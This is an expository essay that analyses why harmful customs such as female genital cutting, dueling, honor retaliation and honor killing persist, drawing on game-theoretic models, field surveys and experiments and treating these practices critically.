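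They therefore counted women of the same ethnic group in the same village as a community. Measured this way, rates did cluster near zero and 100 percent, although about a third of the communities were in between. Wander and Shell-Duncan suggest that some of these were in transition, since Senegal had banned cutting in 1999 and a program against it had reached several of the villages. Fula and Jola women also explained that traditions differed between lineages within their ethnic groups. Both explanations are plausible, but if researchers can always divide a mixed community into smaller groups or say that it is in transition, no pattern of rates could count against the model.

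The clustering is also weaker support for the convention model than it looks, because any custom that mothers hand down to daughters, such as a recipe, would produce uniform groups even if nobody punished those who gave it up. The more relevant evidence is that the village still made a difference after Wander and Shell-Duncan allowed for ethnicity. They cite a similar finding from Kenya, where a 2005 study by Hayford linked a girl's risk of cutting to the local rate, even after accounting for her family's education and wealth. Against the model, a 2017 study of West African survey data by Howard and Gibson found that a girl's risk rose steadily with the rate in her mother's ethnic group, with no sign of a threshold.

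Wander and Shell-Duncan also asked 820 of the women what they thought of cutting. These women had been cut themselves, or had daughters who had been or might be. Their ratings of its social advantages formed two clusters, with most cut women near one end of the scale and most uncut women near the other. The Sudan team had looked for two such clusters without finding them. This pattern is consistent with two opposed norms, although women may also come to approve of whatever their own families did.

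The same survey contains a result that fits the convention model poorly. If families were caught in the bad equilibrium of the marriage game, the survey should have found many mothers who opposed cutting but expected their girls to undergo it. Fewer than 1 percent of the 820 did, while 44 percent supported cutting and either expected it for girls in their family or were unsure. This doesn't refute the model, because a mother who agrees that it is "better if our girls are circumcised" may only mean that it is better given how other women treat an uncut girl. But it doesn't suggest that many mothers want to abandon cutting and are waiting for others to stop first.

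### Pressure from other women

If cutting in Senegambia is a convention, it doesn't seem to be mainly about finding a husband. *Dynamics of change in the practice of female genital cutting in Senegambia* (Shell-Duncan, Wander and colleagues, 2011) drew on the same survey and on 300 interviews and 28 group discussions. Of the women surveyed, 72 percent disagreed that an uncut girl would have difficulty finding a husband. Nobody in the interviews or discussions said that cutting led to a richer or better husband. About 12 percent of marriages joined a woman and a man from opposite traditions, and in about half of these the woman was uncut. Cutting was linked to marriage mostly indirectly, through the belief, held by 51 percent of the women, that it helped a girl stay a virgin until her wedding.

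The trouble for an uncut bride came from the other women in her husband's household. A man in rural Gambia told Shell-Duncan and colleagues that when one of two co-wives is uncut, the other always calls her *solima*, an insult for an uncut woman. The researchers concluded that cutting was a convention among peers. Being cut shows other cut women that a girl has learned to respect her elders and deserves a place in their circle. Younger women gain useful connections, and older women gain power and prestige.

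Similarly, in *It's a woman's thing*, a study of the Kassena-Nankana people of northern Ghana, women of all ages said they needed to be cut to be accepted by other women in the extended household. One woman described constant mockery and said an uncut woman would be seen as "a social outcast".

Peer pressure works in much the same way as pressure from the marriage market. If b is the value of belonging to a circle of women instead of the value of a marriage, the game is unchanged, and each circle should still end up with everyone cut or no one cut. Peer pressure therefore can't explain the mixed villages of Gezira unless the circles are smaller than the villages. They may well be, since the women who matter most to a bride could be the dozen or so she lives with. Such circles would also answer the Sudan team's argument that cutting and non-cutting pools can't last side by side, because the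 team's extended game lets families choose their pool, and a girl can't choose her relatives.

According to Shell-Duncan and colleagues, Mackie allowed that peer pressure might sustain cutting independently, but he considered marriageability the "main engine of continuation". In Senegambia, its influence seems weak. *The role of older women in contesting norms*, a later study from the region, lists many other concerns that researchers have linked to cutting, including ethnic identity, coming of age, religion, honor and hygiene. A convention theory in which people could be coordinating on any of these is more likely to be true than Mackie's original, but it is much less specific about whose behavior has to change.

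### Families with different thresholds

The marriage game gives every family the same b and c, and therefore the same tipping point. Mackie wrote in *Female Genital Cutting* (2000) that a critical mass within an intermarrying group, not necessarily a majority, could end the practice. This works if the remaining families will follow once the critical mass has stopped cutting. In *Persistent Norms and Tipping Points* (2016), the economist Novak dropped the assumption that families are alike and gave each one its own threshold, the local rate of cutting above which it will cut its daughters. A family that thinks God requires cutting may have a threshold of zero, while one that has watched a girl nearly bleed to death may refuse even if everyone else cuts.

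Two imaginary villages of 100 families each illustrate the consequences. In both, 40 families will cut whatever the others do and 40 never will. The villages differ only in the remaining 20 families. In the first village, all 20 will cut if at least half of the village does. In the second, their thresholds are spread evenly from zero to 100 percent.

| Rate that families expect | Families that cut, first village | Families that cut, second village |
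|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40 |
| 25% | 40 | 45 |
| 50% | 60 | 50 |
| 75% | 60 | 55 |
| 100% | 60 | 60 |

A cutting rate is an equilibrium when the share of families that choose to cut equals the share everyone expects. The first village has two stable equilibria, at 40 and 60 percent, and a tipping point at 50. The second has only one equilibrium, at 50 percent. If a campaign there temporarily lowered the rate to 25 percent, 45 families would want to cut and the rate would climb back. Some families in both villages respond to their neighbors, yet neither village settles near zero or 100 percent. Mixed rates like those in Gezira therefore show that neighbors' choices don't decide what every family does, though those choices may still matter.

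Novak tested the idea with survey data on more than 7,500 women in Burkina Faso born between 1949 and 1995. Nobody can observe a family's threshold directly, but the family's choice sets a limit on it. A family that cuts when the local rate is 80 percent has a threshold of 80 percent or less, and one that abstains has a threshold of 80 percent or more. In *Why Do Harmful Norms Persist?*, her summary of the work, Novak puts the country's tipping point between 70 and 95 percent and thinks that many communities have already fallen below it. At the same local rate, girls with educated parents were 20 percent less likely to be cut, which suggests that educated parents had higher thresholds, although they probably differed from other parents in many ways.

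Novak told Koldas (2020), in *Beyond the Tipping Point*, that she hoped her paper would be "a nail in the coffin" for the coordination theory. Her own estimate supports Mackie more than that remark suggests. If a country's tipping point is above 70 percent, many families there cut only because nearly everyone else does. In the marriage game, a tipping point in that range would mean that families rated the harm of cutting at between 40 and 90 percent of the value of a marriage. Her method also assumes that families respond to the local rate, since it treats a family that ignores its neighbors as having a very low or very high threshold.

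Her earlier work with Marc Bellemare and Tara Steinmetz is a stronger point against Mackie. They attributed 87 percent of the variation in the persistence of cutting in West Africa to differences between individuals and households. If cutting were purely a convention, nearly all of the variation should have come from differences between communities.

### After the marriage requirement faded

The Arsi Oromo, a mostly Muslim farming people in south-central Ethiopia, tied cutting to marriage more closely than almost any other group. After two families agreed on a match, the bride underwent a cut or nick to the clitoris about a month before the wedding, and nobody would marry her without it. This requirement has since disappeared. In a 2010 survey, mothers reported that 87 percent of their married daughters aged 35 or over had been cut, compared with 53 percent of those under 25.

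Myers, Gurmu and colleagues (2025), in *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia*, interviewed 5,163 Arsi Oromo adults, nearly everyone in nine neighboring zones. Only 6.3 percent said they would want cutting for a daughter or a son's wife. Support ranged from 1.4 to 12.1 percent by zone. It was 12.1 percent in one of the two largest zones and 2.3 percent in the other, though their residents were similar in age and schooling.

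Hardly anyone felt pressure to cut. About 90 percent of the adults expected their neighbors to disapprove of a family that arranged it. Even among supporters, 78 percent expected disapproval and only 3 percent expected approval. Someone who supports cutting while expecting the neighbors to disapprove is not following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense.

These supporters tended to have social ties to one another, however. About half of the adults also named the people they chatted with, respected, could borrow money from, and would consult about a daughter's wedding. People were more likely to favor cutting if someone they chatted with, respected, or could borrow from favored it. The researchers call this contagion. A single survey can't show whether friends persuaded one another or like-minded people became friends, but the researchers consider persuasion more likely because few people would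 choose their friends by their views on cutting. People showed no preference for wedding advisers who shared their view.

Myers and colleagues conclude that cutting is not a coordination norm in this community. They are probably right about the present, but Mackie's model also predicts low support once a group has passed its tipping point. They reply that support has stayed low but not negligible for too long to fit that explanation, though they concede that nobody has specified how quickly a convention should collapse. The mothers' reports suggest a decline over ten years or more, which is slower than the collapse of footbinding in Tinghsien but does not rule out a tipping point.

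The 6.3 percent figure is almost certainly too low. Cutting has been illegal in Ethiopia since 2005, and people may not admit to an interviewer that they favor it. In 2016, researchers who used an indirect method in the same population estimated support at 22 percent. The new survey also measured only what people wanted, and the current rate of cutting in these zones is unknown.

### Different reasons for the same practice

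Somalia comes closest to Mackie's original account. Several Somali women interviewed in *I just wanted to be like everyone else…* linked cutting to men's demand for a virgin bride, and one said that a mother asked to spare her daughter would reply, "And who will marry my girl?" Mandinka and Wolof communities in Senegambia also seem to follow conventions, given their nearly uniform traditions, but there the pressure comes mainly from other women. The Arsi Oromo who still support cutting appear to do so out of conviction, which they may have adopted from friends. Conviction probably explains much of the cutting in Gezira too, but the evidence there is indirect.

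Even one country can contain several patterns. For *Does it matter what others think?* (2025), Gichohi, Kotsadam and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 parents in five regions of Ethiopia. Many who said that cutting should stop had a cut daughter and still planned to cut. The convention model predicts such reluctant parents, but Wander and Shell-Duncan found hardly any in Senegambia.

Families within a single village can also have different reasons for cutting, and some families' reasons can depend on what others do. In the first imaginary village, the 20 families who follow the majority cut only because the 40 convinced families do. If the 20 all pledged to stop, the rate would fall from 60 to 40 percent and stay there. If someone instead changed the minds of 11 convinced families, the rate would drop to 49 percent, the 20 followers would stop too, and 29 families would still cut.

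## Why did dueling and codes of honor survive among people who paid for them?

A man who accepted a challenge to a duel fought because of what others would conclude about him if he refused, not because he wanted to match what others did, as a family does in the marriage game. People may follow a norm that rests on reputation in this way even if they think it is wicked.

A duel was a prearranged fight between two men, with deadly weapons and agreed rules. In Europe it was mostly an aristocratic practice and lasted from about 1500 to 1900, according to Allen and Reed's *The Duel of Honor* (2006). European settlers brought it to America, where it lasted longest in the South. *Lethality and deterrence in affairs of honor* (Ahn, Shea and Sandford, 2023) identifies 56 United States senators who took part in at least one "affair of honor", a quarrel that gentlemen handled under the dueling code,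 whether or not anyone fired a shot. That is about a fifth of the senators from states that tolerated dueling.

### What a refusal revealed

An affair of honor began with an insult, often an accusation of lying. The offended man wrote to ask for an explanation, and either side could end the matter by conceding. If neither did, a challenge followed. If a man refused the challenge, his opponent was entitled to "post" him, or publicly declare him a coward.

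The public had some reason to believe such a notice. Suppose that a hundred gentlemen include ten cowards, who will refuse any challenge, and thirty brave men who think dueling is wrong. If the thirty fight anyway, everyone who refuses is a coward. If just one of them refuses on principle, a stranger who hears that a man has refused will put the chance that he is a coward at ten in eleven. The man can explain his principles, but a coward would give the same explanation. If all thirty refused, the chance would fall to one in four, and refusing would damage each man's reputation much less. Each opponent of dueling therefore has a reason to fight as long as the other opponents do.

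Alexander Hamilton, the first Secretary of the Treasury, opposed dueling but still fought a duel with Vice President Aaron Burr. In April 1804 an Albany newspaper printed a letter reporting that Hamilton had called Burr a dangerous man and expressed a "still more despicable opinion" of him. Burr demanded an explanation. Hamilton replied that he could not confirm or deny an opinion that nobody had specified. The quarrel grew, and according to Library of America's *The Duel* (2024), Burr eventually wanted an apology for every insult Hamilton had ever made against him.

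The National Park Service's *Hamilton-Burr Duel* summarizes the reasons Hamilton wrote down before his duel with Burr. He objected to dueling on moral and religious grounds, did not want to abandon his family or his creditors, bore Burr no personal ill will, and stood to "hazard much" and perhaps gain nothing. But he couldn't honestly apologize, because he had meant what he said. He also expected to be needed in some future public crisis, and thought his ability to be useful then would depend on "a conformity with public prejudice in this particular".

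Hamilton called the public's view a prejudice, so he did not share it, but he expected other people to keep judging him by it. Catilina and Wright, in *The Deadlist of Games*, model a duelist's choice with three quantities: the cost of fighting, the cost of shame and the value of courage. Most of Hamilton's objections fall under the cost of fighting. The shame that worried him was a loss of influence, and it outweighed the rest.

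On July 11, Hamilton and Burr met at Weehawken, New Jersey, where Hamilton's eldest son had died in a duel three years earlier. Hamilton had decided beforehand to waste his first shot, and his bullet hit a tree. Burr shot him in the abdomen, and Hamilton died the next day. Since Hamilton planned to miss, he could not have been trying to win, and he needed only to face Burr's fire to keep his standing. He may also have expected to survive, since he had been through ten earlier affairs of honor without injury to anyone.

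The textbook *Elements of moral philosophy* later condemned him for knowingly following a prejudice while disregarding his principles and the claims of his wife and children. That is a serious moral objection, but it doesn't show his prediction was wrong.

### What did the duel screen for?

A signal separates two kinds of people if one kind would lose more by sending it than they would gain by being believed, and the other kind would lose less than they would gain. Allen and Reed argue that the duel worked this way, screening for social capital, the connections and trust that a man built up over years in good society, which nobody could observe directly. Politicians at the time handed out offices through patronage and needed men they could rely on. A well-connected man would risk a duel to keep his place because he expected a lifetime of favors from it, while an interloper had less to gain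 and would decline.

How well the screen works depends on how dangerous the duel is. Ahn and colleagues, citing Schwartz, Baxter and Ryan (1984) in *The Duel*, give an 1836 estimate that the chance of dying was one in 14. Suppose, for illustration, that a place in political society is worth 100 to an insider and 20 to an interloper, and that both rate their own death as a loss of 700. The expected loss from a duel is then 50, so the insider fights and the interloper doesn't. If only one duelist in 70 died, the expected loss would be 10 and both would fight, so observers would learn nothing about which was the insider. If one in five died, the expected loss would be 140 and neither would fight.

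Kingston and Wright (2010), in *The Deadliest of Games*, think the quality at stake was creditworthiness. Southern planters owed large debts that lenders could call in at short notice, but they held their wealth in land and enslaved people and couldn't quickly turn it into cash without heavy losses. If lenders came to believe that a planter was a liar, they might all demand payment at once, much as depositors run on a bank. Kingston and Wright argue that it made sense for planters to risk their lives to protect their credit, and that dueling faded where banks began to judge borrowers by their accounts instead of their character.

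A gentleman could also have sued over an insult, but winning may not have cleared his name. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that courts of the time were reluctant to accept truth as a defense, so a man could win his case even if the insult was true.

Ahn and colleagues tested these accounts against 130 newspaper reports from the early 1860s. Of the duels with a known cause, just over a third arose from politics, about 15 percent from military disputes, 11 percent from personal insults and only 6 percent from money. They take this as evidence against Kingston and Wright's credit theory, but a charge of lying in a political quarrel could also frighten a man's creditors, which weakens that evidence. Hamilton's statement is harder to reconcile with the theory, since he listed his creditors among his reasons not to duel.

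Allen and Reed report some evidence against their own theory. They found no duel that led to a patronage appointment, and a man could hold office without ever dueling. But a screen works mainly by keeping people out, and a man whom nobody had challenged had nothing to prove. The careers of men who refused a challenge would be a better test. *Harper's Weekly* wrote in 1859 that in many states a politician who would not fight could not win votes.

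The screening accounts and the newspaper evidence both indicate that a duelist was protecting his place in a group whose members had to trust one another without being able to check. They differ on which group mattered most, and it may well have been a different one for an English courtier than for a Mississippi planter.

### Pistols and seconds

Duelists chose poor weapons if their main aim was to kill each other. Dueling pistols were beautifully made but had short, smooth barrels and no sights, and they often misfired. Gunsmiths had known for centuries that cutting grooves inside a barrel made it more accurate. In eighteenth-century Ireland, sword duels killed 39.4 percent of the men who fought them, while pistol duels killed 5.6 percent.

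Duels with unreliable pistols tested a man's willingness to face danger better than sword duels did. The better fencer usually won a sword fight, so an expert risked little by accepting a challenge, while a beginner risked a great deal. Unreliable pistols exposed both men to roughly the same danger, so accepting showed much the same willingness in each.

Each man brought a second, a friend who represented him. The seconds carried the letters and tried to settle the quarrel, because a man who proposed a compromise himself might look afraid. They also made sure the fight was fair. Hamilton's and Burr's seconds measured ten paces, cast lots for positions and loaded the pistols in each other's presence, according to their *Joint statement on the Duel* (University of Groningen).

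Kingston and Wright guess that a duelist had about an even chance of surviving. That can't be right for American politicians, because Ahn and colleagues found that 41 of the senators they studied were shot at in duels and only three died. The death rate in newspaper reports is 27 percent, but editors were more likely to print a story if somebody had died.

### Was dueling efficient for gentlemen?

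Ahn and colleagues argue that it may have been. In their model, two rivals compete for public esteem and can libel each other. A man's public standing is θ(1 − γl/(1 + l)), where θ is his standing without libel, l is the amount of libel against him, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how damaging the libel is. A duel removes a share α of the damage, so his standing becomes θ(1 − (1 − α)γl/(1 + l)). For example, if θ is 10, γ is 0.8 and l is 1, libel cuts his standing to 6. If a duel removes three quarters of the damage, his standing recovers to 9.

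The rival can foresee that a duel would undo his libel and might get him shot, so the threat of a challenge can keep public argument civil without anyone firing. In the simulation, moderately dangerous pistols gave the best results. Libel fell as duels became more dangerous, until nobody dared to issue a challenge. Libel then rose again because the threat had lost its force.

Some of the newspaper evidence fits. Political quarrels were about 28 percentage points less likely than others to go from a challenge to a fight, which may mean that the challenge alone achieved much of what the challenger wanted.

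But the model simply assumes that the penalty for refusing a challenge is too severe to risk, and that penalty is what trapped Hamilton. It also treats personal attacks as distortions that the public would be better off without. Hamilton believed that Burr was dangerous and said so. Newspaper editors, whose job included saying such things, were often challenged. A threat that deters slander also deters true warnings, and the voters who would have benefited from those warnings had no say in the arrangement. Even among gentlemen, dueling was efficient only compared with having no remedy. A court that could establish whether an accusation was true would have served most of them better.

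### How dueling ended

Bans did little while the public still despised men who refused a challenge. New York and New Jersey had both outlawed dueling by 1804, so Hamilton and Burr rowed across the Hudson to New Jersey, where the penalties were lighter. Southern juries often acquitted duelists. Ahn and colleagues found a record of only one execution after an American duel, in Illinois, and the man's dishonorable conduct seems to have counted against him more than the killing.

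In Britain, too, the law treated killing a man in a duel as murder, but juries rarely convicted. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues in *The Honor Code* (2010) that moral arguments didn't end the practice there either, because everyone had known them for centuries. In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought the Earl of Winchilsea, who had accused him of bad faith over a bill to admit Catholics to Parliament. Wellington missed, and Winchilsea fired into the air and apologized. By that time a growing popular press was reporting duels to readers who found them absurd. Clerks and shopkeepers had also begun to fight duels, so fighting one no longer marked a man as a gentleman. In Appiah's view, dueling died out when people began to find it ridiculous. Within about twenty years of Wellington's duel, it had almost disappeared from Britain.

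Appiah's account fits the idea of dueling as a screen, because dueling no longer separated gentlemen from shopkeepers once shopkeepers could do it too. A change in the army's rules probably also helped end dueling. In 1844, after an officer killed his brother-in-law in a duel, the army declared that honorable men could apologize for an insult and accept an apology. Unlike a ban, this changed what others could infer from a man's refusal to duel.

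Allen and Reed instead link the end of dueling to the end of patronage, once governments began to appoint officials on merit. The timing in Britain doesn't fit this explanation well. Competitive examinations for the civil service began in 1855 and became general only in 1870, by which time hardly anyone was dueling, though patronage may have been weakening before the examinations began.

Hamilton's death set off a campaign against dueling in the northern United States, and public opinion turned. Burr was politically ruined there, while Nashville welcomed him as a minor hero. A duel could restore a man's name only among people who took duels seriously. Of 80 *New York Times* articles on duels in the 1860s, eight were sarcastic or strongly condemned the practice, compared with none of 50 in the *Richmond Daily Dispatch*. Northern mockery seems to have had little effect on southerners, which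 suggests an important limit to Appiah's explanation: ridicule works when it comes from people whose respect the duelist wants.

Southern dueling then collapsed quickly. At least five duels involving past, present or future senators took place in each decade from 1800 to 1860, and none in the 1860s. Ahn and colleagues credit the stronger courts and federal government that followed the Civil War. They cite research showing that before the war there were fewer duels where the state was stronger, as measured by the number of post offices. But stronger courts may better explain why dueling didn't return than why it stopped, because the collapse came during the war, before people had reason to trust any new courts. The war itself killed about one in eight white Confederate males between the ages of 10 and 44, and it overturned the slaveholding society in which a gentleman's reputation had mattered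 so much.

Men went on fighting over their honor. In January 1900, two young officers with a wartime quarrel met by chance in a hotel lobby in Frankfort, Kentucky, and opened fire. One of them and four bystanders died, according to *Humanities* magazine's *Honorable Hotbloods* (2008). Under the dueling code, they would have fought in an empty field, away from bystanders.

### Retaliation where the state is weak

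Outside the world of gentlemen, a reputation for fighting back often protected a man's property. A thief can drive off a herd of sheep in one night, and many herding regions had no sheriff to call. According to the standard theory, which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen developed for the American South, men needed to be known as tough and quick to retaliate to deter thieves, and whole communities came to prize that reputation (Uskul, Cross and colleagues, 2024).

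Retaliating after a theft usually leaves a herder worse off, so it is not obvious why a sensible one would do it. Thrasher and Handfield (2018), in *Honor and Violence*, explain it with a game that the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson devised to explain price wars. A challenger decides whether to rob a herder. If he doesn't, he gets 0 and the herder gets a. If he does and the herder gives way, the challenger gets b and the herder gets 0. If the herder fights, the challenger gets b − 1 and the herder usually gets −1. Both a and b are between 0 and 1. A few herders are tough and would rather fight than give way, but nobody can tell which ones.

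If q is the chance that the herder will fight, the challenger's expected gain from a robbery is b − q, so he stays away when q is greater than b. In a single encounter, an ordinary herder should give way. But if others are watching, giving way proves that he is weak, and every later challenger will rob him. If he fights, he loses 1 now but leaves them unsure whether he is weak. When a is 0.5, fighting is worthwhile if it deters more than two later challengers.

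So ordinary men fight almost as readily as tough ones until they have few encounters left. Being honorable in such a society means little more than not yet having been proved weak. The same logic applies in prisons, where inmates test a newcomer with small assaults to find out whether he will fight, according to the sociologist Diego Gambetta, whom Thrasher and Handfield cite.

A fierce reputation protects a herder if other people notice what he does and conclude that he is dangerous to rob. Unlike a family in the marriage game, he doesn't need them to copy him. He is even safer if his neighbors have no such reputation, because thieves will go to them instead.

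Retaliation can turn into a feud, which the legal historian William Ian Miller defines as a hostile relationship between two groups (quoted in First Things' *Art of the Feud*). Thrasher and Handfield use the game to explain why feuding families typically take turns. After a killing, only the victim's family has a reputation to repair. Once that family retaliates, the other has to repair its own. The violence can therefore go on for generations without becoming a war.

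In *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures*, Nowak, Gelfand and colleagues (2016) simulated a population of agents who each followed one of four strategies, summarized in the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*. Aggressive agents attacked anyone who seemed weaker. Honor agents always fought back when confronted, whatever the odds. Interest agents called the police. Rational agents fought back if they were stronger and surrendered if they were weaker.

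Honor agents, who always fight back, survived when the authorities were ineffective, even in very harsh environments. When the authorities were reliable, both honor agents and aggressive agents died out. When the authorities were somewhat reliable, the numbers of both groups rose and fell like those of predators and prey. This is probably because aggressive agents live off those who give way, until honor agents wear them down. Once few aggressors are left, fighting back brings honor agents more injuries than protection, so they lose ground and the aggressors return.

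A simulation like this shows that the theory is coherent, but not that real codes of honor arose this way. Prisons offer some evidence that they can. The political scientist David Skarbek found that as American prisons filled up in the twentieth century, the informal rules among inmates, which depended on everyone knowing everyone else, stopped working. Gangs took over with strict codes about who could use violence and when, and these codes weren't inherited from a herding past.

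### An insult in a corridor

In *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996), Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues tested whether the southern code still affected how men felt and behaved. They recruited white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the North or the South. As some of the students walked down a narrow corridor, a man working for the experimenters bumped each of them with his shoulder and called him an "asshole". The other students, who served as a comparison group, walked through undisturbed.

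Observers saw more anger than amusement in 85 percent of the insulted southerners and 35 percent of the insulted northerners. In a second experiment, the researchers measured cortisol, a hormone that rises with stress. It rose 79 percent in insulted southerners, 33 percent in insulted northerners, and about 40 percent in students from either region who had not been insulted. In a third, a 250-pound man who was six feet three walked straight at the student down a corridor too narrow for both of them. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside when he was about nine feet away, earlier than northerners did, but insulted southerners waited until he was about three feet away. The insult made little difference to northerners. Insulted southerners also tended to think that a witness would now see them as less manly, as we would expect if reputation was the issue.

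These students had left the South for a northern university, so they weren't typical southerners, but living in the North could just as easily have weakened the effect as strengthened it. Hans IJzerman and colleagues got a similar result in 2007 with 42 Dutch male train passengers, half of whom they bumped and insulted. Among the insulted men, those who believed strongly in honor were angrier and less afraid than those who didn't. This supports the link between the code and the reaction, but it doesn't show where the southern code came from.

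The evidence for the herding explanation is weaker. Nisbett and Andrew Reaves argued that white southerners committed more homicides in areas suited to herding than in those suited to farming. *Herding and Homicide* (2000), by Rebekah Chu, Craig Rivera and Colin Loftin, reexamined the evidence and found little support for the claim. Southerners may react more strongly to insults for some other historical reason, such as slavery or the weakness of southern courts.

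Whatever its source, the code seems to have outlived its use. The students in the corridor had no herds to protect and could have called the campus police. Thrasher and Handfield also cite the economist Pauline Grosjean, who found in 2014 that southern counties with more Scottish and Scots-Irish settlers in the eighteenth century still had higher homicide rates two centuries later. She found no such pattern in the North, where settlers from the same places had encountered stronger institutions. A code that people needed in 1790 apparently could survive where the state was slow to replace it, and then persist because parents taught it to their sons.

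### When does a solution become a trap?

Retaliation threatens the person who did the wrong. In an honor killing, a family instead murders one of its own members, almost always a woman, because it believes she has broken the local rules on sexual conduct. Thrasher and Handfield argue that this too can be a signal, since the killers usually want the community to know. If a family only meant to frighten its other daughters, it could keep the killing private.

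In one model, a scandal about one daughter has put her sister's marriage at risk. The groom's family can't tell whether the sister has kept the rules. Its payoff is 1 if it accepts a bride who has, 0 if it accepts one who hasn't, and *a* if it refuses. The bride's family gets 1 from a lasting marriage, but only *b* if it expects further scandals, because the marriage may later fail. Punishing the first daughter reduces her family's payoff by *c*. If *c* is between *b* and 1, only a family that expects no further scandal will punish her, so the groom's family can treat the punishment as a credible signal.

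The benefit depends on x, the share of brides who have kept the rules. The table gives average payoffs when a is 0.5, b is 0.4 and c is 0.6.

| | Groom's family | Family of a bride who kept the rules | Family of a bride who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.3, no signals | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 0.3, signals | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0 |
| x = 0.8, no signals | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| x = 0.8, signals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |

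When x is 0.3, the groom's family would refuse every bride if nobody sent signals, so signals allow some marriages to go ahead and leave no family worse off. When x rises to 0.8, the groom's family would accept any bride if nobody sent signals, and brides' families would do much better. But if everyone already expects a signal, a family that doesn't send one looks guilty, and the groom's family refuses. No bride's family can safely be the first to stop, even though all of them would be better off without the practice. The grooms' families still gain a little from it, so even in this model the practice is not strictly inefficient.

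Hamilton was in a similar position, since he could not stop observers from seeing a refusal to duel as cowardice. In both cases, a code traps people when the danger it guarded against has faded but others still draw the old conclusion from a refusal to follow it. Retaliation can trap people in the same way, because even where the police are reliable, the first man to call them may look weak to neighbors who settle disputes themselves.

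Thrasher and Handfield's account of honor killing is plausible, but they tested it against other people's case reports, not new data. They admit that some families hide a daughter's conduct instead of punishing it, which would be the wrong choice if a public killing reliably restored the family's name. Research on genital cutting in Sudan also shows that a neat model of the marriage market can fail when tested. Thrasher and Handfield's model counts the woman's death only as c, a cost to her family, so the table's result that no family loses from signaling leaves out her own loss.

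Honor killings have also occurred among migrants from South Asia and the Middle East in Western countries, where the police and courts are far stronger. Old habits of mind may be part of the reason. Thrasher and Handfield suggest that email is another, because it lets relatives follow a family's reputation across the world. A father in a Western city may still depend on the good opinion of people in the village he left years ago to marry off his other children.

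## How can a norm persist when most people privately reject it?

Hamilton disliked dueling, but he was probably right about how the public would judge a man who refused to fight. With some other norms, most members of a group privately dislike the rule, yet they follow it and even scold people who don't. Punishment can produce this result, as can mistaken beliefs about what other people want, and a norm is hardest to dislodge when it rests on both.

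### Punishment can sustain cooperation "or anything else"

In 1992 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how cultures evolve, published "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups", a model of how large groups cooperate when each member does better by leaving the work to others. Punishing shirkers can sustain cooperation, but it leaves the punisher worse off. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) later noted, members who cooperate and leave the punishing to others therefore do better than those who punish.

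Boyd and Richerson's model includes members who cooperate and punish, members who cooperate but don't punish, and members who cooperate only after someone has punished them. These types can coexist if one person gains more from the group's cooperation than he loses by coercing everyone else, which is unlikely in a big group. The result changes when the model includes "moralistic" members, who follow the rule and, as in Axelrod's model, punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish. If punishment hurts enough, a group of moralists is stable, because nobody who joins it can do better by behaving differently.

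A simplified version of the model shows why the content of the rule doesn't matter. In a group of 20 moralists, each member gives up c by following the rule. A member who breaks it keeps c, but each of the 19 others takes p from him, so everyone follows the rule as long as 19p is greater than c. A member gives up k to punish an offender. If he refuses, he keeps k, but about 18 others then punish him, so he punishes as long as 18p is greater than k. Members rarely have to give up k, because people break the rule only by mistake.

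Neither condition includes the rule's effect on other people. Suppose that c is 5, p is 1, and each member who follows the rule also takes 2 from every other member. Everyone then loses 43 compared with having no rule, 5 from their own compliance and 38 from the compliance of others. But a member who stops on his own saves only 5 and loses 19. If each member who follows the rule instead gave 2 to every other member, everyone would be 33 better off than without it, but each member would face the same choice, because the good or harm he receives from the other 19 doesn't depend on what he does.

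The model shows that a group can stay in such a state, but not how it got there. A single moralist among people who ignore the rule would have to punish all of them without help and to his own detriment.

### Fines for not wasting money

An experiment at Monash University in Melbourne tested whether people would use punishment to uphold a wasteful rule. The experimenters put 232 students into groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, every student received 30 units of money and could put up to 20 into a common pool. In the usual version of this game, the pool grows before the members share it, so contributions make the group richer. At Monash, some groups got back exactly what they had put in. Others got back only 80 percent, so those groups did best if nobody contributed. In each version, half of the groups could also punish, by spending one unit to take three from another member.

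| Average contribution per round | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Group gets back 100% | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Group gets back 80% | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Of the students who could punish, 72 percent did so at least once. High contributors did most of the punishing, and low contributors received most of it. Revenge is an unlikely explanation, because the experimenters didn't tell students who had punished them and shuffled everyone's labels after each round.

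The extra contributions in the 80 percent version cost each student 10.8 units over the whole game, not counting the fines. That is less than 2 percent of what they received, and an average contribution of 3.4 out of 20 is far from full compliance. Still, the students who could punish one another ended up poorer because punishment led them to contribute more.

This result does not go as far as "anything else." A student who put one unit into the wasteful pool lost 0.8 and gave 0.2 to each of the other three, so contributing still looked generous. The students probably applied a familiar rule about doing one's share in a setting where it did harm. The result does not show whether they would have enforced a rule without that appeal.

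The experiment also doesn't show that they disliked the rule. The experimenters asked 115 other students to rate how appropriate each contribution was, and paid them for giving the most common answer. More than half rated a contribution of zero "very inappropriate". The payment rewarded a correct guess about others, so the ratings measure what the students thought the norm was, and some of them may have thought it silly. Before rating, thirty of the students saw the record of a group that had used punishment in the wasteful version. The more punishment they saw, the more strongly they condemned contributing nothing. This is only a correlation in a small sample, but it suggests that people learn what a group disapproves of by watching whom it punishes.

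### What everyone thinks everyone thinks

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's private views in public because of social pressure. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) recounts one of his examples, support for communism in the Soviet Union. People feigned enthusiasm for fear that their neighbors would denounce them, and the neighbors feigned it for the same reason.

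In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately reject a norm but wrongly believe that most others support it. The psychologists David Krech and Richard Crutchfield described it in 1948 as a situation where "no one believes, but everyone thinks that everyone believes". People can falsify their preferences without creating this mistaken belief, since everyone in a police state may know that everyone else is lying. In 1968, most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other whites favored racial segregation. In a 1993 study, college students were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they thought other students were.

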